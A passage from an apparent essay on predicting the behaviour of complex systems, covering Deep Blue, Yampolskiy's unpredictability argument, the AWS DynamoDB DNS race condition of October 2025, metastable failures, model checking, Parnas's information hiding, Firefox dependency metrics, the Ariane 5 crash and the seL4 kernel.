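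When programmers can't state the goal exactly, they have to write down a substitute, and a system can do well on the substitute without achieving the goal. This happened to some extent even in chess, because Deep Blue had to rely on estimated scores. Hsu wrote that chess computers optimise precisely what their programmers tell them to, and this sometimes led to strange play. His team had to add chess knowledge that wasn't in any book. But they could notice such problems because every game had an undisputed result, and they changed some of the scoring weights between games in 1997.

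Medicine has no such clear result. Campbell said he wouldn't want computers to take over diagnosing and treating patients, because much of what matters is hard to capture in data. If a patient gets worse, the treatment may have been wrong or the illness may have been untreatable. An observer could confidently predict that a system would get a high score and still not know whether its patients would be better off. This would also be a problem for designs in which people can read an AI's goals but not its knowledge, since someone would still have to write the right goals.

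The fixed rules of chess also give the program a complete list of the legal moves and the exact position each one leads to, and minimax needs both. Outside a game, a system's forecast might leave out an action somebody could take, or an effect nobody had thought of, like the cloth in the toaster. The system could then cause harm even if its aims were exactly what its engineers intended.

The rules of chess also made it safe not to know Deep Blue's moves in advance. It could only make legal moves, so the worst possible outcome was that IBM lost a game. A general AI's unpredicted actions wouldn't have this limit unless someone imposed one.

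### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to prove that people can never predict what a system smarter than they are will do. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He argues that if a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

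Yampolskiy limits the conclusion to predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently". The word "consistently" is necessary because even a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. The proof also depends on what counts as being smart. Given several centuries, a person could in principle work through one of Deep Blue's searches by hand and get its move without becoming better at chess in the ordinary sense. To exclude this case, Yampolskiy would have to count speed as part of intelligence.

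Even if one grants all that, the proof covers only exact prediction. It depends on the inference that whoever can predict the system's decisions can also make them, and weaker predictions don't support that inference. Someone can know that Deep Blue never accepts a draw, or that it will beat a beginner, and still be unable to play like Deep Blue, because neither fact identifies which move to play. A person can therefore make property and outcome predictions about a far more capable system without contradiction.

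Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He writes that we can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He also quotes the example that, given what we know about chemistry, no system, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold using non-radioactive chemical reagents.

Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever make 100 per cent safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow from his proof. To know that a system is safe, people need to know that it will never do certain things, and they can know this without knowing what else it will do. He also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a method for deciding such questions about every program but doesn't rule out a proof about one program.

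His paper contains a better reason for worry, which is that there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal, most of them unsafe. In chess, any legal route to a win is acceptable, but a taxi that gets its passenger to the airport on time has still gone badly wrong if it hit a pedestrian on the way. Besides reliably predicting the outcome, the engineers of a system that acts in the world would have to show that it never takes a harmful route, and to do that they would first have to specify which routes are harmful.

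## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025: readable parts and an unforeseen interaction

Engineers can sometimes describe a harmful outcome in one sentence and still not foresee how their system will reach it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet, runs a database called DynamoDB. Other programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. The software that updates DynamoDB's DNS entry should obviously never delete the addresses in use. Late on 19 October 2025, it deleted them in AWS's Northern Virginia region, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours.

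### How the address record became empty

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program. A *planner* monitors DynamoDB's load balancers, the machines that spread incoming requests across its servers. It regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. *Enactors* carry out these plans by changing the DNS records. Three enactors do the same work independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails.

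AWS hasn't published the code, but its description of an enactor amounts to roughly this:

```
plan = latest plan
if plan is newer than the plan in use:
    for each endpoint:
        apply plan to endpoint       # retry until it works
    delete plans much older than plan
```

DynamoDB has several endpoints, which are names customers use to reach it. The enactor checks only once, before it starts updating the endpoints, that its plan is newer than the one in use. It usually finishes before the result of that check is out of date.

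On 19 October, one enactor had to keep retrying and fell far behind. Meanwhile, the planner wrote many newer plans, and a second enactor applied one of them to every endpoint and began deleting old plans. At about the same moment, the late enactor reached the main endpoint and replaced the newer plan with its own. Its check had been correct at the start but was now stale. With invented plan numbers, the order of events was:

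| Late enactor (plan 110) | Fast enactor (plan 145) | Plan in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that 110 is newer than 109 | | 109 |
| | Checks that 145 is newer than 109 | 109 |
| | Applies 145 | 145 |
| Applies 110 | | 110 |
| | Deletes old plans, including 110 | None |

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the delay in a conference talk, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The enactors use a lock that lets only one of them change an endpoint at a time. An enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. The team expected all three enactors to fail to get the lock about equally often, but this time one failed several times in a row. Howard also described a third enactor installing an even newer plan during the clean-up. AWS's written summary mentions only two enactors, but both accounts describe the same stale check.

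The enactors keep installing new plans, which might have replaced the empty record within moments, but every update failed. According to Howard, each update also had to save a pointer to the plan in use, so that an operator could go back to it, and the DNS service accepted either both changes or neither. The plan in use was gone, and the enactors' code couldn't handle a pointer to nothing. Engineers had to repair the record by hand.

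### Sensible rules and a missing precondition

Each of these rules looks sensible when read alone. One check is enough if applying a plan is quick. Deleting old plans keeps the DNS service from running out of space for records. The team had considered the case where an enactor installed a slightly older plan, which was harmless because a newer one would soon replace it. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to the failure: the multiple enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the saved pointer. All five were meant to make the system more reliable or easier to reason about.

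The clean-up was safe only if no plan old enough to delete was in use. The clean-up code didn't ensure this. It relied on every other enactor's check still being correct when that enactor applied its plan. The lock couldn't guarantee that, because it stopped two enactors from changing an endpoint at the same time but not from changing it in the wrong order. As with the automatic brake that mixed metres and feet, the pieces looked correct and the fault was in how they fitted together. The brake would have failed its first test, though, whereas the enactors worked for years.

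### Counting the possible orders

A *race condition* is a fault that appears only when the steps of separate processes happen in certain orders. Each process carries out its own steps in sequence, but another process's steps can fall anywhere between them. Each possible combined order is called an *interleaving*. If one process has m steps and the other has n, an interleaving is fixed by which m of the m + n places in the combined order belong to the first process. There are therefore (m + n)!/(m! n!) interleavings, where m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m.

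Two 10-step processes can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!), or 184,756, ways. Adding a third 10-step process raises this to about 5.55 trillion. Someone who reads each process's program from top to bottom sees 10 steps each time.

The possible orderings in the enactors' race can be counted by hand. Suppose that each of the two enactors in the table has three steps (check, apply and clean up) and skips any plan that has already been deleted. Their steps can interleave in 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways. The record ends up empty only if the late enactor checks before the fast one applies its plan, then applies its own plan between the fast one's "apply" and "clean up" steps. The two "apply" steps must therefore be next to each other, with the fast enactor's first. The two checks come before them in either order and the two clean-ups come after them in either order, so 2 × 2 = 4 of the 20 interleavings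 leave the record empty.

These 20 orders are far from equally likely. An enactor normally finishes long before its plan is old enough for another enactor to delete, which is why the fault stayed hidden. Howard said a test of this code might run a million times without producing the bad sequence. If the test did fail once, an engineer might rerun it, see it pass and blame the test environment.

Newcombe and colleagues (2015), in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, warn that people are poor at judging how often "extremely rare" combinations of events occur at millions of requests a second. In 2013, AWS's storage service, S3, was already handling 1.1 million requests a second at busy times. At that rate, a one-in-a-billion event happens about every 15 minutes.

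### From one record to servers and load balancers

The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and no program could open a new connection to DynamoDB through its main regional endpoint. Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. Howard said that hundreds of alarms went off and that the team took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Many of the team's recovery tools relied on the enactor, the part that had broken. The engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., and customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes as stored copies of the empty answer expired.

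By then the failure had spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. An EC2 program called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server's state every few minutes. The check depends on DynamoDB, so leases began to expire. Existing virtual servers kept running, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

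When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 a.m., the manager started to renew the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the manager queued new ones. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which cleared the queues. The manager had restored all the leases by 5:28 a.m.

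New virtual servers also need network settings, and the program that distributes these now had a large backlog. From 6:21 a.m. the settings arrived increasingly late, so some servers started without a working connection. This disrupted the system that checks the health of AWS's load balancers. Checks on healthy machines alternately failed and passed, so AWS's software repeatedly took those machines out of service and put them back. The extra work slowed the health checks and triggered an automatic mechanism that removed more capacity.

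Engineers switched that mechanism off at 9:36 a.m. Network settings were arriving normally again by 10:36 a.m., and EC2 had fully recovered by 1:50 p.m. The engineers switched the mechanism back on at 2:09 p.m.

The website where customers ask AWS for help failed in a different way. It moved to another region as planned. Its designers had built it to bypass a system holding account data if that system didn't respond successfully, but they hadn't prepared for a wrong response. The system returned invalid data, so the website locked out legitimate customers.

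### Why recovery lagged behind the repair

The lease manager stayed stuck for almost two hours after DynamoDB was working again. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this kind of failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own behaviour keeps it there after the shock has ended. Bronson and colleagues observed that such failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

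*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a simple example in which a server can answer 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds sends its request again, up to three times. The load rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returns to 9.5. Ten minutes later, the queue is still full and the server is doing almost no useful work.

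When about 100 requests are waiting, a new one waits about 10 seconds, and its client sends another copy before then. If every attempt times out, each request reaches the server four times, so 9.5 requests a second can become as many as 38. The server is then busy with requests that clients have already given up on. In the simulation, cutting new requests to 8 a second let the server recover quickly.

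DropletWorkflow Manager fits this description well. The trigger ended at 2:25 a.m., but attempts that timed out created more attempts, and recovery began only when engineers reduced the work. The later backlog of network settings fits less clearly, because an ordinary queue can also take hours to empty.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports and concluded that metastable failures had caused at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they studied across the industry, and operators usually had to shed load or restart machines.

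Companies often accept the risk because it makes their systems cheaper to run. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, which is a fast store of recent answers, deals with 90 per cent of requests, the system can handle 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, the database receives all 3,000, ten times what it can handle.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how parts are combined. Each part would recover from a shock on its own, but its recovery disturbs another part, whose recovery disturbs the first. For example, a client that retries unanswered requests and a server that works through its queue can together stay overloaded indefinitely. Recovery from a shock is therefore not a composable property. In this example, Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the server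 could avoid the lasting overload by handling original requests before retries.

They also redesigned a program that wakes servers and puts them to sleep for a large gaming platform, where the number of active servers had kept oscillating. Their version puts a server to sleep only after replacements have had time to wake. They proved that it returns to the right number of servers after any temporary wave of crashes, assuming among other things that its messages arrive reliably. The proof doesn't require identifying the harmful cycle beforehand.

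### Having a computer search the orders

AWS engineers already had a way to find races like the one in the enactors. Since 2011, according to Newcombe and colleagues, they have written short models of their designs and used a computer to search them for errors. Many of these models are in TLA+, a language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport based on simple mathematics. A model lists the relevant variables, their starting values and the steps each process can take. The engineer adds an invariant, a condition that must always hold, such as "the plan in use has not been deleted".

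A *model checker* is a program that begins with the starting state and tries every step any process could take next. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no new ones. If the invariant is false in any state it reaches, the checker prints the sequence of steps that led there.

The checker visits each state only once, however many interleavings lead to it. Two processes of 10 steps each have 184,756 interleavings but only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, because each process can have completed anywhere from 0 to 10 steps. Real models have more states, because different orders can leave different values in memory. If the search finishes without finding an error, the engineer can predict that the property holds in every run of the model.

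Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, modelled AWS's published account in the model checker Spin, with one planner and two enactors. Spin found the fault after storing 23,201 states. In its example, the fast enactor applies plan 4 and starts its clean-up, which deletes plans 1 and 2 but leaves plan 3 because it is too recent. The slow enactor then applies plan 3. When the fast enactor resumes its clean-up, it deletes plan 3, which is now in use. Younas removed the fault by making the relevant steps *atomic*, meaning that no other process can act between them.

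Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, had ChatGPT translate this model into TLA+. The translation treated an enactor's whole job as one atomic step, so the race could not occur. The race appeared once Demirbas split the job into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. An engineer who assumed the job was atomic would have got a clean result from the checker and a false sense of security. Demirbas and Younas also knew from AWS that there was a race to look for, which Younas acknowledged was an advantage.

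The stronger evidence comes from faults that AWS found before they did any harm. Newcombe and colleagues report that one engineer extensively tested the part of DynamoDB that copies data between data centres and wrote informal proofs that it was correct. A model checker then found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest such sequence took 35 steps, and reviewers had missed the bug in both the design and the code. In another case, a team found a bug after months of testing, then designed and reviewed a fix. The model checker found the original bug in seconds and showed that the fix didn't work.

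Many engineers struggled to learn TLA+, so AWS also adopted an existing language called P, which it has developed further since 2019. A P model consists of separate programs that exchange messages, which is closer to how Amazon's developers think about their systems. Brooker and Desai describe in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* how the S3 team used P when changing the storage service so that anyone who reads a file always gets the latest version. P helped the team remove several design errors early in development.

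### What the models leave out

Model checking is little help against retry storms, in which every step can follow the rules while the answers arrive too late to be useful. Newcombe and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that tools could predict sustained slowdowns of this kind. Brooker and Desai report that AWS has since turned increasingly to simulations that include timing and probability.

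Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues published a set of such tools in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), five months before the outage. They tested a server that handles 10 requests a second, with clients that wait 5 seconds and retry up to five times. After a surge, the server stayed stuck if its queue could hold 150 requests but recovered if it could hold only 35. A full queue means a 15-second wait in the first case and a 3.5-second wait in the second, so only with the longer queue do all clients time out. A rough mathematical model took seconds to analyse and a more faithful simulation took minutes, but engineers still had to confirm the results with resource-intensive tests on the real system.

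The code may also differ from the model. Engineers who learned about TLA+ usually asked Newcombe and colleagues how they knew that the code matched the verified design, and they answered, "we do not know". In 2023, AWS built PObserve, a tool that checks whether the P model allows the recorded behavior of a running system. It can catch a mismatch only if the mismatch shows up in a recorded run.

### What Amazon did about the DNS system

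By 2023, a search of the company's code had found more than 100 TLA+ models, including work on DynamoDB, according to slides from AWS (2023). But Howard said that the team had no model of the DNS system. The team built one in TLA+ after the outage, with help from Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant.

The model showed that the original design was correct. Over the years, the code had drifted from that design in small details, which introduced the race. Howard concluded that even a model from the beginning wouldn't necessarily have helped. That is true if engineers check the model once and then put it away. Newcombe and colleagues describe a better practice, in which engineers add each change to the model and check the model again before making the change. When DynamoDB's engineers did this for a feature that moved data between data centres, the checker found a bug in their first design. But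 the practice only works if somebody recognises that a change matters enough to put in the model, and small details of the code may not look like changes to the design.

The team then had Amazon Q compare the model with the code that had been running on the day of the outage. Some of the differences were harmless simplifications, such as the model's use of a fixed list of plans where the real planner keeps producing new ones. Others had led to the race. The engineers corrected the code and repeated the comparison. They had validated the fix by 22 October and installed it in every region by 28 October. AWS had switched off the automation worldwide and did not fully restore it until then.

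Howard warned that the assistant, which had earlier mistaken an effect of the outage for its cause, still needs human judgement. A comparison of this kind can miss a difference, whereas a proof about the code itself, like the one researchers completed for the seL4 operating-system kernel, doesn't depend on anyone spotting the difference.

AWS is also trying to limit the damage from faults that nobody predicts. It is dividing DynamoDB into separate copies called *cells*, each with its own DNS name and its own planner and enactors, so that an empty record would cut off only one cell's customers. AWS also promised to add tests of how the lease manager recovers, and to make the program that distributes network settings limit new work based on the length of the queue.

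## Module boundaries in Mozilla and in the Ariane 5 rocket

Amazon's cells limit how far a fault can spread. Modules can similarly limit how far a change spreads through a program, depending on where programmers draw the boundaries.

### Two designs for one index

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text and lists all their *circular shifts* in alphabetical order. A circular shift moves words from the front of a line to the end, one at a time. The line "ships leave harbour" appears as "harbour ships leave", "leave harbour ships" and "ships leave harbour", so a reader can find it under any of its words.

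The conventional design follows a flowchart, with one module for each step. An input module stores the lines, packing four characters into each memory word. A shifting module makes a list of where each circular shift starts, a sorting module puts that list in alphabetical order, and an output module prints the result. A master control module runs the others in turn. The modules pass their results through tables in memory, so each module's programmer has to know exactly how the tables are laid out.

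In Parnas's alternative, the information-hiding design, a line-storage module holds the text. Other modules can access the text only by calling that module's functions, such as `CHAR(r,w,c)`, which returns character c of word w in line r. The shifting module has a matching function for the circular shifts, so other modules can treat the shifts as if they were stored lines, whether or not they are in memory. The sorting module has a function, `ITH(i)`, that returns the number of the shift that comes ith in alphabetical order.

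Parnas then listed five decisions that a programmer might later want to change, and worked out which modules each change would affect:

| Decision that changes | Flowchart design | Information-hiding design |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into a memory word | Every module | Line storage |
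| Keeping a list of where shifts start, not the shifts themselves | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
| Sorting everything before printing starts | Sorting, output | Sorting |

In the information-hiding design, a programmer can unpack the characters and rewrite `CHAR` so that it still returns the same character for the same three numbers. In the flowchart design, unpacking the characters means changing every module that reads the table.

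Parnas pointed out that the two designs could end up as identical machine code. They differ only in what a person has to know to understand or change a part. Someone reading the flowchart design's output module also needs to know something about input, shifting and sorting, because how those modules work determines what is in the tables. Parnas concluded that the flowchart design can be understood only as a whole. He thought this wasn't true of the information-hiding design, but called that his subjective judgment. So even whether someone can understand one part on its own can depend on where the module boundaries are.

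Parnas's rule was to begin with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to design each module to hide one of them from the other modules. In an earlier paper, *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (Parnas, 1971), he had argued that it is harmful to tell people outside a module's team how the module works inside.

The rule is harder to follow than it sounds, and Parnas broke it himself. His specification of the shifting module fixed the order of the shifts, which other programmers didn't need. This ruled out a version that produced the shifts in alphabetical order and left the sorting module with nothing to do. He called this a design error. The information-hiding design could also be slow, because its modules call one another so often. Parnas suggested a tool that would insert a module's code wherever it was called. The boundary between modules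 might then disappear from the running program but would remain in the source code that people read.

### Measuring how far a change can reach

Parnas's example was a program a good programmer could write in a week or two. To see whether boundaries help in much larger programs, researchers use a *dependency matrix*, a table with a row and a column for every file. A mark in a square means the row's file depends on the column's file, for example by calling one of its functions. If file A calls B and B calls C, a change in C can affect A even though A's code contains no reference to C.

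*Propagation cost* is the average share of a program's files that a change in one file can reach, directly or through such chains. Suppose that a small browser has four files, where `window` calls `page`, `page` calls `font` and `font` calls `disk`:

| | window | page | font | disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **window** | itself | direct | indirect | indirect |
| **page** | | itself | direct | indirect |
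| **font** | | | itself | direct |
| **disk** | | | | itself |

A change in `disk` can reach all four files, a change in `font` three, a change in `page` two and a change in `window` only one. The average is 2.5 files out of four, so the propagation cost is 62.5 per cent. This is also the share of squares with an entry, 10 out of 16.

For thousands of files, a computer does the same thing with matrix multiplication. Let M be a matrix with a 1 for each direct dependency and a 0 everywhere else. M² has a positive number wherever a chain of two dependencies joins two files, M³ does the same for chains of three, and so on. Adding these matrices, along with a 1 for each file's dependence on itself, gives a positive number wherever a chain of any length joins two files. The propagation cost is the fraction of entries in this sum that are positive.

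Adding or removing a single call can change the propagation cost a lot. If a programmer has `disk` call `window` to display an error message, every file can affect every other and the propagation cost rises to 100 per cent, though each file is still about as easy to read as before. If the programmer instead removes the call from `page` to `font`, the program splits into two unconnected pairs of files and the propagation cost falls to 37.5 per cent.

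### Linux, Mozilla and Firefox

*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2005) used this method to compare the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser. Linux was open source from the start, whereas Netscape had developed Mozilla's code inside the company before publishing it in 1998. The researchers chose versions with similar numbers of source files and recorded which files called functions in others. A change in one file could affect about 17 per cent of the files in the first version of Mozilla but only about 5 per cent of those in Linux.

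Mozilla's developers then redesigned it to make it more modular, and its propagation cost fell to under 3 per cent, lower than that of Linux. In a program of 1,000 files, this would reduce the average number of files that a change to one file could affect from about 170 to fewer than 30.

The gap between Linux and Mozilla is hard to interpret because an operating system and a browser do different jobs. MacCormack and colleagues called their results exploratory. Mozilla's redesign is better evidence because the product can be compared with its own earlier version. It suggests that programmers who set out to improve a program's boundaries can greatly reduce how much of the program a change can affect.

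They may have to keep working at it, though. Almossawi (2013), in *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?*, measured 23 major releases of Firefox, the browser that grew out of Mozilla. Propagation cost rose from 4 per cent in version 1.0 to 24 per cent in version 5.0, then levelled off. These figures are comparable with each other but not strictly with the earlier ones, because Almossawi used a different tool and included more types of file. Over the same releases, the code inside the files became simpler on average. In an average release, a change to a randomly chosen file could directly affect about 10 files and indirectly affect about 2,300. Someone who read Firefox one file at a time could have seen the code improving without noticing that a change could now affect a larger share of the files.

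Propagation cost can overstate how far a change will spread, because it counts every file that the change could affect, even if a good interface would stop it. Almost every module in Parnas's information-hiding design depends on line storage, yet a programmer can change how the characters are packed without editing those modules.

It can also miss connections. In Parnas's flowchart design, master control calls the other four modules, and they don't need to call one another. Counting only calls fills 9 of the 25 squares, for a propagation cost of 36 per cent. The information-hiding design has six modules and more calls between them, which fill at least 17 of the 36 squares, or 47 per cent. The flowchart design looks better by this measure, even though two of the five changes would affect all its modules. Those modules depend on one another through the layout of a shared table, and a count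 of function calls leaves out that dependence. In a later set of slides, *Modularization by Information Hiding*, Parnas described such links as "almost invisible connections between supposedly independent modules".

### A conversion carried over from Ariane 4

A module can also depend on something outside the program. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of software whose correctness depended on the rocket's flight path. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the findings of the official inquiry board.

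The fault was in the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's own computer sends these measurements to the rocket's main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5's system had practically the same design as Ariane 4's, and its software in particular had hardly changed.

Part of this software aligns the unit before launch by working out which way is down and which way is north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results mean nothing after lift-off. It still ran for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from more than ten years earlier. If the countdown of an earlier Ariane stopped in the last few seconds, continued alignment let the launch team restart without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new one. They used this feature once, in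 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would have common software. The board presumed that they hadn't wanted to change something that already worked well.

The alignment software calculated a number called the *horizontal bias*, which is related to the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The software stored the number in 64-bit floating-point format, which can hold fractions and extremely large values, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so about 30 seconds after lift-off the horizontal bias was too large for the 16-bit format, and the conversion caused an error. The alignment software would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

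The programmers had checked every operation that might cause an error of this kind and found seven variables at risk. Protecting a conversion takes computing time, and they had set a target of using no more than 80 per cent of the computer's capacity, so they protected only four of the variables. They reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

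They were right about the horizontal bias for Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept it well within the limit. But the project's partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The source code contained no direct reference to why they were unprotected. The reasoning was in the project's documents, but there were so many that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice it.

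### Why the backup failed too

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, and the main computer was supposed to switch to the standby unit if the active one failed. The two units had identical hardware and software and measured the same flight, so the same conversion failed in both. The standby unit stopped first, and the active one followed within about a twentieth of a second.

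Both units stopped because their specification required a unit to respond to any such error by reporting the failure, saving a record of it and shutting down its processor. The board traced this rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of preparing only for random hardware failures. If a component breaks in one unit, it makes sense to shut that unit down and use the other. But a design mistake is present in every copy, and here the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working.

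The active unit's last transmission included diagnostic data about the failure. The main computer treated this as flight data and swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned so sharply that air pressure tore the boosters from the main stage, and this triggered the self-destruct system, which worked as designed.

Engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding the unit artificial sensor signals matching Ariane 5's planned flight. After the accident, a simulation using the real trajectory reproduced the failure. Before the launch, though, the supplier's specification included no trajectory to test the unit against. The engineers who simulated whole flights used a software stand-in for the unit, partly because they considered the real one already fully qualified. The board accepted their technical reasons but thought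 it risky to assume that separate tests, or earlier flights on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for Ariane 5.

### Would a written precondition have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that the mistake was to reuse a module without a precise specification. In *design by contract*, a programmer writes each routine's precondition into the code, along with what the routine promises in return. Meyer had created a programming language, Eiffel, with built-in support for this. He and Jézéquel proposed that the conversion should have begun like this:

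```
convert (horizontal_bias: INTEGER): INTEGER is
    require
        horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

They asked whether this would have prevented the crash and answered "probably yes". A computer can check preconditions automatically during tests, so a test might have caught the error. They put more weight on human reviewers. They thought any competent team would have seen the condition in the code, checked whether every call satisfied it, and immediately found the conflict with Ariane 5.

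Garlington, who had worked on flight-control software for military aircraft since 1984, doubted almost every step of this in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). He wrote that the programmers might never have written the condition, because they had concluded that the value couldn't get too large. They might also have written it incorrectly, as Jézéquel and Meyer did. Jézéquel and Meyer's routine takes an integer, but the Ariane 5 error happened while the computer was converting a floating-point number to an integer, before their precondition could have applied. The precondition also sets no lower limit, so it would accept a number below −32,768, which would cause the same failure.

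Garlington also argued that the unit's supplier couldn't have checked even a correct condition, because it didn't have the trajectory. The main contractor had it, but had helped decide to leave the trajectory out and might not have questioned that decision in a review. Automatic checks wouldn't have helped in testing either, because the tests never simulated Ariane 5's flight. Jézéquel and Meyer themselves thought the engineers would probably have turned the checks off in flight to save computing time. Leaving them on might not have saved the rocket, because a violated precondition raises an error and the specification required the unit to shut down after any error.

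Another problem with checking every call is that the horizontal bias is an internal value of the alignment software, so the code that calculated it and the code that converted it both came from Ariane 4. A reviewer who looked only at new Ariane 5 code that called the old unit would have found no call to the conversion. To use the precondition, someone would have had to work out what horizontal velocity would push the bias past its limit, state that velocity as a restriction on the whole unit, and compare it with Ariane 5's planned flight.

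The board wanted a statement of this kind. It noted that the unit's specification listed no operating restrictions that followed from its implementation, and wrote that such a list would have helped to identify the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. The board's finding supports Jézéquel and Meyer's main point about reuse, but not their confidence that a condition inside the conversion routine would have been enough. Garlington thought that a realistic test of the whole system would very likely have caught the fault without any contract in the code, and the simulation after the accident supports his view.

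The two sides disagreed less than it first appeared. Dewar, who advocated Ada, the language the failed software was written in, agreed that interfaces should state what they require but rejected the claim that using Eiffel would have prevented the accident. On a web page that collects the debate, Jézéquel answered that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it somewhere new.

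### An assumption behind the boundary

Parnas's five changes all happen inside the program he was designing, and hiding a decision in one module protects the other modules when that decision changes. On Ariane 5, the rocket changed while the alignment software stayed the same. Hiding the module's details did not protect against this. It made the problem harder to see, because an engineer who treated the unit as a finished component had no reason to look at a number conversion inside it.

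When programmers hide how a module works, they also tend to hide the conditions under which it works. Parnas partly allowed for this in his line-storage module. Its functions came with restrictions on how other programmers could call them, and a call that broke a restriction went to an error-handling routine that those programmers had to supply. This interface leaves out how the module stores characters but includes what its users must do for it to work. The Ariane unit's specification left out both the conversion and its limit. The Mars Climate Orbiter's software broke a rule about units of measurement that its documents stated correctly, whereas Ariane 5's designers had no stated limit to follow. Even a machine-checked specification can include only the limits that somebody thinks to put in it.

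Nobody can write down every condition that a module relies on. Garlington warned that reviewers with too many assertions to check might overlook the one that matters, and that writing and analysing them would take time away from other safety work. But the programmers had already identified only seven variables as risky, and the horizontal bias was one of them. They could have listed the three they left unprotected, with their limits, in the unit's specification.

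The European Space Agency (ESA) decided that it would switch off the alignment software after lift-off, that it would stop the unit from shutting down its processor when it detects a fault, and that it would test the unit's electronics with simulations of real trajectories. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the programme would also give the rocket's designers better information about how each piece of equipment behaves, including when it fails, and give the equipment's makers better information about how the rocket would use it in flight. The specification that passed between the supplier and the rocket's designers had left out both the 16-bit limit, which the supplier knew about, and the trajectory, which the designers knew.

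## The seL4 kernel: what a complete specification and proof can predict

The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, wrote down what the kernel must do and had a computer check their proof that the code does it. Ariane 5's engineers, by contrast, left a number conversion unprotected because of an argument that held only for Ariane 4.

A *kernel* is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. It controls which program runs next and which memory each program can use. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) point out in *seL4* that a fault in the kernel can therefore undermine everything else on the machine. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which keeps only what has to run in privileged mode. File systems, network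 software and the drivers that operate devices run outside it, as ordinary programs. That left the kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions.

### One scheduler at three levels of detail

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The *abstract specification* states what each operation does. The *executable specification* adds the data structures and algorithms for doing it. The third is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand to make it fast.

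The scheduler shows how they differ. It chooses which *thread*, a program or part of a program that the kernel can pause and resume, gets the processor next. In plain words, the abstract specification of this choice is:

```
switch to any runnable thread, or to the idle thread
```

The idle thread does no useful work. The executable specification is more definite:

```
for each priority, from highest to lowest:
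    for each thread in the queue for that priority:
        if the thread is runnable:
            switch to it and stop
        otherwise:
            remove it from the queue
switch to the idle thread
```

The C code does the same with arrays and *pointers*, which are stored memory addresses.

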